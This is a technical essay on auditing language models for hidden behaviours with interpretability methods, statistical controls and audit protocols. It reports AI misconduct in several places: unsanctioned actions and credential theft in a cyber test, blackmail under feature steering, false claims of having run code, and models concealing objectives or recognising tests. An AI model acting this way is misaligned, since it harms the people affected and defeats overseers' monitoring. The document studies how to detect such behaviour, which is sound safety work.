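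Accidental behaviours may be harder to find than deliberately trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Comparing a model with an earlier version also fails if the earlier version has the same fault. On the other hand, the AuditBench models had been trained not to confess, and some accidental faults are obvious from a model's answers. For example, Opus 4.6's replies in Russian were noticeable without looking at its activations, although descriptions of those activations helped explain why it gave them.

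Wu and Che also applied their atlas to a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen2.5 framed social issues in terms of law and order on every prompt in their test set, and suppressing a direction from the leftover part reduced this to 42%. The suppression left a hundred answers on subjects such as mathematics and recipes essentially unchanged. This is evidence that the direction influences the framing, but there was no known cause to check the finding against. Wu and Che warn that the same features might have looked ordinary if the panel had included models with more similar training.

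Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both planted and accidental behaviours. The method doesn't rank features. It trains a small random share of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will learn to show it more readily. The score is:

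R = (behaviour after training a share of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them)

Researchers planted five behaviours in Qwen3-8B that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls, but training 5% of the weights could. This training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, though the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

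Kane and colleagues tested the method on an accidental behaviour, the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. The method therefore works on at least one fault that nobody planted, but the auditor has to suspect the fault before testing for it. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

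Accidental behaviours are also harder to score. Nobody has a full list of them, so researchers can count the faults that a tool finds in an ordinary model but not the ones it misses. AuditBench has a related problem, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had. An agent that reported only those quirks would have failed the test, even if they were all real.

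## Which tests and controls should an audit pass?

When nobody has planted a behaviour in a model, an auditor has no known correct answers to check a list of features against. But the auditor can test the audit procedure on a system with nothing to find and see whether that procedure still produces a convincing list.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

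*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has a similar problem. One of its examples is BERT, an older language model, with all its learned weights replaced by random numbers. A simple classifier trained on this network's activations could still tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing. Even with random weights, the word "awful" produces its own pattern of activity, which a classifier can learn to use.

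The paper therefore recommends comparing a model with random copies of itself:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

The film-review result disappeared in a comparison with 100 random copies. Every layer of the ordinary BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers trended towards doing so. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the copies.

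Some findings still hold after this comparison. In Pythia-160M, the initial representations of place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and random layers on top of them preserved about 38%. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its initial representations contained.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations in random BERT, but not the "keys" feature in GPT-2, which really was more active on the failures. An audit therefore needs one control for chance correlations and another for real differences that are unrelated to the cause of the failures.

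### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on feature dictionaries. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge which words activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every word received a new random representation each time it appeared.

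A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. But Heap and colleagues don't conclude that trained features are meaningless. Features in later layers fired on a wider variety of words in the trained models than in the random ones, where they fired on only one or a few. The gap in label scores between trained and random models was also larger in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap in a one-layer model. As an extra check, an auditor can look at how many different words a top feature fires on, because random networks also produce features that fire on a single word.

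Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and limited what the dictionary could learn. In one version, the feature directions kept their random starting values. In another, the encoder's directions did. In a "soft-frozen" version, the feature directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. These are the main comparisons:

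| Measure | Fully trained dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores for rebuilding variance and changing facts come from the soft-frozen version, whose features are only partly random. Each feature must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance rebuilt fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

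Fixed random directions did much better at detecting concepts, scoring 0.70 in one comparison, the same as the fully trained dictionary. For this test, Korznikov and colleagues chose the feature whose average activity differed most between texts with and without the concept, which is how many audits rank features. Among 73,728 random directions, a few will separate almost any two sets of texts fairly well. If the top feature from a random dictionary separates the audited texts as well as the top feature from the trained one, the separation is not evidence that the model uses the trained dictionary's feature.

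Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. The dictionaries found mostly the most common features, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare behaviour. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

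### Choosing the best of thousands

Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 24,576 features between GPT-2's failures and successes. Even if no feature were related to failure, testing each at the usual 0.05 level would give about 1,229 false alarms (24,576 × 0.05).

Picking the highest-scoring of many features also inflates its score. With 61 failures and 239 successes, the Cohen's d of a feature unrelated to failure has a standard error of about √(1/61 + 1/239), or 0.14. The largest of 24,576 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 4.1 standard errors above zero, which here is a d of about 0.59. Researchers usually consider that a medium-sized effect. The "keys" feature's score of 2.93 is far too high to be due to chance, but in an audit of this size, chance alone would produce a top score of about 0.6.

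Holm's correction limits the probability of reporting even one false feature. The auditor sorts the p-values of all K features from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. For 24,576 features, the smallest p-value has to be about 0.000002 or less, so few weak but real effects will pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/K, then reports the k features with the smallest p-values. To report 100 of the 24,576 features, the auditor needs 100 p-values of about 0.0002 or less. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee holds for independent tests and for one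 form of positive dependence. Dictionary features often fire together or compete for a limited number of active places, so the auditor can't assume either condition.

Testing on fresh data helps more than either correction alone. If the auditor picks 100 features using one set of prompts and tests only those on another set, Holm's correction starts at a threshold of 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which is about 250 times less strict. Selection also doesn't inflate the effects measured on the second set. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. The drawback is that features left out of the first selection are never tested on the second set.

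An auditor who uses paired answers can measure the effect of selection by shuffling labels, one of the controls that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. Swapping "misaligned" and "acceptable" within a pair reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to every feature's score. The auditor swaps the labels in randomly chosen pairs, ranks the features again, records the top score, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real top score doesn't exceed about 95% of the shuffled ones, chance could explain it. The test requires no new runs of the model and remains valid when features are correlated.

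Intervention experiments also need to account for multiple tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that measuring causal effects doesn't solve this problem. If an auditor ablates thousands of features on a few prompts each, some will seem to matter by chance.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Ablations take computing time, so an auditor will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But with ordinary p-values, stopping this way raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm rather than 5%.

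Khera solves this problem with e-values in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect (Wang and Ramdas, 2020, *False discovery rate control with e-values*), so a large e-value is evidence of an effect.

An e-value is like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that ablating a feature will raise the loss on the behaviour. In a simple version, ablating a useless feature is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The gambler stakes half of the money each time, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a lost bet multiplies it by 0.5. The average factor is 1, so the gambler can't profit on average from a useless feature, whatever rule they use for when to stop. The probability that the money ever reaches 20 on a useless feature is at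 most 1/20. An auditor who waits for 20 before declaring an effect therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the results.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often ablating the feature raises the loss. If it does so on 80% of prompts, staking half the money each time typically reaches 2,000 after about 40 prompts. If the rate is only 60%, staking half loses money in the long run, but staking a fifth reaches 2,000 after about 380 prompts.

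For many features at once, Wang and Ramdas propose a rule called e-BH. The auditor sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (k × α)

where α is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. The auditor then reports the top k features. With 1,000 features and α = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Features reported | E-value that each one needs |
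|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 200 |

Ten features with e-values of exactly 2,000 all pass. If only nine have that e-value and the rest are small, the auditor reports none, because reporting nine would require an e-value of 2,222 for each.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the proof. If the auditor reports R features, each useless one among them adds 1/R to the false share. A reported feature has an e-value of at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. A useless feature's e-value averages at most 1, so the feature adds at most α/K on average. Even if all K features are useless, the false share averages at most α. The proof holds however the features are related, which is the advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg.

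This safety makes e-BH conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often produces far fewer false findings than the auditor was willing to accept, so it also misses real ones. Wang and Ramdas agree that methods based on p-values usually detect more when their assumptions hold.

Khera tested 89 candidate features of GPT-2 small on the names task and found six at α = 0.05, so each needed an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs, a rival method that compares each feature with an artificial copy unrelated to the outcome, found none. On an invented task with known answers, the e-value method produced no false findings in ten runs.

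The guarantee covers only what the test measures. If another feature can compensate for the ablated one, the ablation may change nothing, in which case the method will miss the feature. The guarantee also fails if the auditor picks the candidate features using the same prompts that later supply the e-values. Guo and colleagues add that validating features by ablation alone doesn't test whether their attribution scores predicted the effects.

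*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same betting idea to put a confidence interval around an effect's size, and the interval stays valid however often the researcher checks it. The method needed 102 tests to establish that a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small restores at least 90% of the behaviour on the names task, while a method that ignores how little the results vary needed 1,875.

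Asiaee also shows how much the answer depends on the intervention. A reduced version of a small image classifier matched the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was one in two. An auditor can't determine from the confidence interval which of these tests is relevant.

### How much overlap is enough?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stable list should have an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They call the number tentative and want researchers to discuss it more widely before it becomes a standard. A circuit that falls short could still be published with a warning about its reliability.

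The 0.8 threshold is stricter for short lists. Two top-100 lists reach it if they share 89 features. Two top-10 lists have to share nine, and two top-5 lists have to be identical, because sharing four gives only 4/6, or 0.67.

The index also counts a swap between two near-duplicate features as a complete replacement, so an audit can fail even though its explanation hasn't changed. An audit can also pass if it picks up the length of the answers every time. The index also depends on the type of resampling. A bootstrap sample repeats some pairs and leaves others out, so its rankings tend to be noisier than those from new pairs. In the circuit experiments, the index averaged 0.561 with the bootstrap and 0.790 with new datasets across all models and tasks.

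For these reasons, a score below 0.8 is better treated as a reason for caution than as a failed audit. A feature that appears in 95 of 100 resamples is worth ablating even if the list as a whole scores 0.5.

### A protocol

These steps put the checks in the order in which an auditor would carry them out.

| Step | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim beforehand | Changing the question to suit the result | A few hours and some flexibility |
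| 2. Hold out prompts and templates | Inflated scores and features tied to one wording | More examples of the behaviour |
| 3. Resample | Features that made the list by chance | Almost nothing if the auditor stores the scores |
| 4. Vary temperature and dictionary | Results that depend on one setting or seed | New completions and a second dictionary |
| 5. Intervene, with matched random controls | Features that only accompany the behaviour, and general damage to the model | Up to hundreds of thousands of model runs |
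| 6. Compare with raw activations and simple prompting | Features that add nothing to cheaper methods | A small amount of extra analysis |
| 7. Test on planted cases | Missed behaviours and false alarms | Training or borrowing test models |
| 8. Publish failures | A record that contains only successes | Time, and some embarrassment |

Before testing a claim, the auditor writes down the behaviour, the grading rubric, the scoring formula, the number of features to report, and a result that would refute the claim. The claim might be that ablating the top ten features lowers the rate of misaligned answers by at least ten percentage points on new prompts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an unsigned website of validity criteria, explains why a label like "deception" also needs a result that would refute it. If the label came from deceptive texts that activate the feature, finding that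 the feature activates on deceptive texts doesn't confirm the label. The claim should fail if steering with the feature doesn't increase deception, or if a dictionary trained from another seed has no matching feature. Auditors can explore freely first, as long as they test what they find on new data.

**Holding out data.** Some held-out prompts should come from templates not used in the ranking, since a circuit that works for one sentence pattern can fail on another. Splitting 35 pairs in half leaves 17 or 18 each for ranking and testing, so an audit of that size would have to collect more pairs.

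To resample without rerunning the model, the auditor has to store one score for each feature on each pair. For two million features and 35 pairs, that is 70 million scores, or about 280 megabytes. Each resample is then a new average of the stored scores.

**Varying the settings.** Repeating an audit at a second temperature requires only new completions, but repeating it with a second dictionary takes much more computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor for each dictionary of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary of two million features for a larger model would take far longer. An auditor who lacks the computing time for a second dictionary can rank the model's neurons instead and see whether they support the same explanation.

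**Intervening.** Random controls should match the tested features in how often and how strongly they fire. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough to test a single feature at the 0.05 level. For 100 features, Holm's correction starts at a threshold of 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 controls. Features with similar activity can share controls, but running 2,000 controls on 100 prompts still takes 200,000 runs. The auditor should also try several intervention strengths. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the agreement between circuits varied most at one intermediate level of noise, so a single setting could give an unrepresentative result. The auditor should also check whether each intervention affects unrelated abilities. For a "deception" feature, the closest comparisons are sarcasm and fiction, where the model writes false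 statements without deceiving anyone.

**Comparing with simpler methods.** The auditor trains a classifier on the raw activations, looks for single words that predict the behaviour (as "keys" did in the GPT-2 audit), and asks the model about the behaviour in plain language. The comparison should also include a random dictionary, particularly if the audit ranks features by activity. If a prompt instruction stops the misbehaviour as well as ablating the features does, the features aren't needed to control it, though they may still help to explain it.

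**Testing on planted cases.** The test set should include models with nothing planted in them, since an auditor who always reports something would otherwise look perfect. It should also be large, because an auditor who finds ten planted behaviours out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and the result applies only to behaviours like the planted ones.

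Teams should publish their failed audits as well as their successful ones. If a team audits 20 behaviours at the 0.05 level and no feature affects any of them, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many behaviours, layers, dictionaries and steering strengths the team tried.

An auditor with little computing time can start by resampling, shuffling the labels and searching for telltale words, since these checks require few or no new runs of the model. A list that fails them isn't worth testing with 200,000 ablations.

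## What would an audit have to show to support a claim about alignment?

An audit that passes these tests can explain one behaviour. A developer deciding whether to release a model must answer a broader question, and might cite the same feature list to support any of four conclusions.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This feature contributed to this incident | Replays of the incident with the feature intact, with it ablated, and with random features ablated |
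| This mechanism drives this behaviour | Interventions on many new prompts that change the behaviour and little else |
| The audit found no such mechanism | A measured rate at which the audit finds such mechanisms when they exist |
| The model is aligned | A low remaining probability for every serious kind of misalignment, in the situations where people will use the model |

### Explaining an incident or a behaviour

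In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

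Suppose an auditor suspects that a "concealment" feature contributed to one of those nine runs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, describes concealment and strategic manipulation features that were active while the model misbehaved, for example by taking credentials from the memory of running programs. These features may have been active without contributing to the misbehavior.

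To test whether the concealment feature contributed to a harmful action, the auditor can restart the run just before the action and sample 100 continuations. Suppose the model takes the action in 80 of them, in 75 of 100 when the auditor ablates random features, and in 30 of 100 when the auditor ablates the concealment feature. Then the feature made the action more likely in that situation. The auditor still can't say that the original run would have gone differently without the feature, because the model also avoided the action in 20 of the unchanged continuations. A single rerun without the action would be even weaker evidence, since 34 of AISI's 43 runs had no unsanctioned actions.

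To support a claim that a mechanism drives a behaviour, an audit has to show that intervening on the mechanism changes the behaviour on many prompts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered multiple-choice questions when the user stated a harmful intent. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. Turning down one refusal feature recovered most of the loss, as expected if that feature was causing the drop.

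The auditor also has to identify the right feature among several that look alike. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both fired on "green" and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. But when they asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing that other feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

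They then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick out the effective feature in ten groups of three to five look-alikes. They scored its rankings from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last), so guessing would average 0.5. Given only the passages that most activated each feature, which is the kind of description most audits publish, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding a list of the later features that each one influences improved this to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355, though ten groups is a small test.

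The same problem arose with features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Amplifying one of the candidate features made it blackmail, and amplifying the others had no effect. Amplifying that one feature was therefore enough to cause blackmail, but Haiku wasn't blackmailing anyone without it.

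### What a dictionary can miss

If an auditor finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest, or the auditor may have missed a deceptive mechanism, for example because the feature dictionary didn't capture it.

The mechanism may lie in the activity that the dictionary does not reconstruct, which for Claude 3 Sonnet was up to 35% of the variance. Even a much smaller gap could matter, because a direction that carries 1% of the variance might determine whether the model refuses a request. For a known behaviour, the auditor can replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and check whether the behaviour persists. If it disappears, the dictionary has left out something the behaviour depends on. The auditor cannot run this check for a behaviour that has not yet been identified.

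A concept may also be spread over many features. Suppose 50 features each contribute 0.02 to a deceptive answer, for a total of 1. If 100 unrelated features each contribute 0.03, they fill the top 100, and none of the 50 appears on the list. Grouping related features before ranking them would help, but the auditor would have to know which features belong together.

Even when the dictionary has a suitable feature, the feature may not fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably features respond to the texts they are supposed to detect:

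sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (all new texts written to resemble its examples)

For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so an inaccurate label couldn't lower the score. They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

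Most features did well, but of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, and one that fires on 80% of relevant texts would fire on five or fewer of its ten about 3% of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82, but it can hardly explain the 23.

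Flaws in the generated texts did not explain the failures either. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were generated, rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave 83% of the real examples the same rating.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A "mathematics" feature may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature does instead, which lets the autoencoder rebuild the activations with fewer active features. Similarly, a "deception" feature might not activate when a model hides a financial loss, if the dictionary has a feature for hidden losses.

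A feature that fires inconsistently also ranks lower. Suppose a deception feature has an activity of 5 when it fires but fires on only one deceptive text in five. Its average activity is 1, so it ranks below an incidental feature with an activity of 2 on every text. An audit that uses OpenAI's attribution score may still find the deception feature, because that score doesn't require the feature to fire.

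A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven designs. Their figures may also overstate the sensitivity that an auditor can expect for rare behaviour. They excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, and would probably have excluded a feature for sabotage.

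Finally, the auditor may never create the situation in which the mechanism operates. If each of AISI's runs had an independent 21% chance of misbehaviour, ten runs would have shown none about 10% of the time. If a behaviour appears in only one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no example. The auditor would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

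These risks compound because an audit succeeds only if every step does. The auditor has to prompt the behaviour, the dictionary has to represent it, the relevant feature has to rank highly, and someone has to interpret it correctly. If each step works 88% of the time when the previous ones have worked, the audit detects the behaviour only 60% of the time.

### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour after an audit finds nothing. Let p be the probability before the audit, d the detection rate, and q the false-alarm rate, which is how often the audit reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none:

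P(hidden behaviour | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If a model has a 20% prior probability of having a behaviour, and an audit has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a clean result lowers that probability to 10%. Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the behaviour, and the audit misses 80 of them. It correctly clears 720 of the other 800. In total, 800 models get a clean result, and 80 of them have the behaviour.

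The detection rate largely determines the answer:

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% | 43% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 3% | 69% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 71% |

If the detection rate is 10%, it equals the false-alarm rate, so the audit's result is no evidence either way. The detection rate must be about 96% for a clean result to reduce the probability that the behaviour is present to 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much less. Even with no false alarms, a clean result at 60% detection would leave a probability of 9%.

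Auditors rarely know the detection rate for behaviour that nobody planted. In AuditBench, average success ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how researchers had planted the behaviour. With the same prior and false-alarm rate, a clean audit would leave an 18% probability that the model has the behaviour if the detection rate were 22%, and 12% if it were 51%. An auditor who thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should use the average, 50%, which also leaves 12%.

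Searching transcripts for misconduct is easier than searching activations for a disposition, but it can still miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company reported three incidents, but later discovered that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth.

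Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the scan could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they're a poor guide to how well the scan would find other kinds of incidents.

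A second clean audit adds evidence only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. In the original example, a second, independent audit with the same error rates would lower the probability from 10% to about 5%. If both audits use the same dictionary and it doesn't cover the mechanism, the second provides no further evidence.

An audit can produce very good evidence on each behaviour it tests and still not show that the model is aligned. If an auditor has reduced the probability of each of 20 independent kinds of misalignment to 2%, the chance that the model has at least one is still 33%. A claim of alignment also requires that the auditor has thought of all the kinds that matter, and that developers and users agree on what counts as misalignment.

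### How developers and reviewers use internal evidence

Developers seldom claim that a model is aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, argues for narrower claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", that the expected harm from misalignment the company knows about is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

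The claim about unknown misalignment is a claim of absence with four supports: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each support separately, and as "very unlikely" on all four together. Combining them this way is sound if the supports can fail independently. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the assessments of earlier models and of the current ones could both be wrong for the same reason.

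Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a doubt about the detection rate in Bayes' rule.

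Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge the company's account of its evidence, but they didn't independently check any analysis of the models' activations. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions.

METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested might have reduced.

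Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It made the change in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Misconduct in transcripts prompted the change, and an internal audit is meant to explain that misconduct afterwards. Lindsey lists the investigations of these incidents among the recent work of Anthropic's interpretability team, because they often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

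The team also wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the text will miss more as this ability grows, so the team is working on monitors that read activations. The team prioritises research that could affect safety work within about 18 months.

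Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. This approach suits audits because researchers can measure how often a monitor catches a specified kind of deception, a rate they could not get from a partial description of the whole network. A developer can then use that rate in an argument about risk.

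### Behavioural tests and their replacements

Laws increasingly require assurance that a model lacks a given property. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour can't provide this assurance. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model without the objective, so the probability stays at 20% however many tests it passes.

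Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators usually get. California's SB-53, for example, expects developers to address catastrophic risks, but legislators dropped the third-party safety determinations that an earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required. Singapore's testing framework came closest to matching its claims to the available evidence, because many of its claims concern things that testers can observe. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the comparison involves judgement about what each text implies, and that behavioural tests are often adequate for questions such as whether a model is biased or has a particular capability.

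Their argument is strongest against a model that conceals its objective consistently. If a model had an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing its objective in each run, 43 runs would expose it 99% of the time. AISI found Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions through ordinary testing. But a model that recognises a test in one run may well recognise it in all of them, in which case more runs add little evidence.

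Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside evaluators internal evidence as well, building on existing voluntary access before release. This evidence would come from linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. They also want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence.

In their most impressive example, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If an audit of a whole model had a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean result would lower a 20% probability that the model is deceptive to about 1%. But the probes classified single responses, and researchers had arranged the deception and knew which responses were deceptive. Nobody knows whether the rates would hold for deception that arose by accident.

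They also cite Anthropic's blind auditing game, although the winning teams could search the model's training data too.

The main objection to relying on internal tests is that they can also produce the same feature list for a model with a hidden objective as for one without it, if the objective lies in activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to close the gap alone. Their case for adding internal evidence still holds if internal and behavioural tests tend to miss different problems, but they haven't shown how often each kind misses one.

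Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verification for any kind of test. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could refute. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it's hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do that. The same doubt would apply to a probe if a developer trained a model until the probe stopped flagging problems.

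Developers could use real incidents to measure how often audits detect behaviour that nobody planted. For example, a developer could give the model from the AISI test to auditors who hadn't heard of the incident, and record how often they discovered its tendency to exceed its instructions. The sample would be small and contain only misbehaviour that someone had already noticed, so the measured rate would probably be higher than the rate for misbehaviour that is harder to see.
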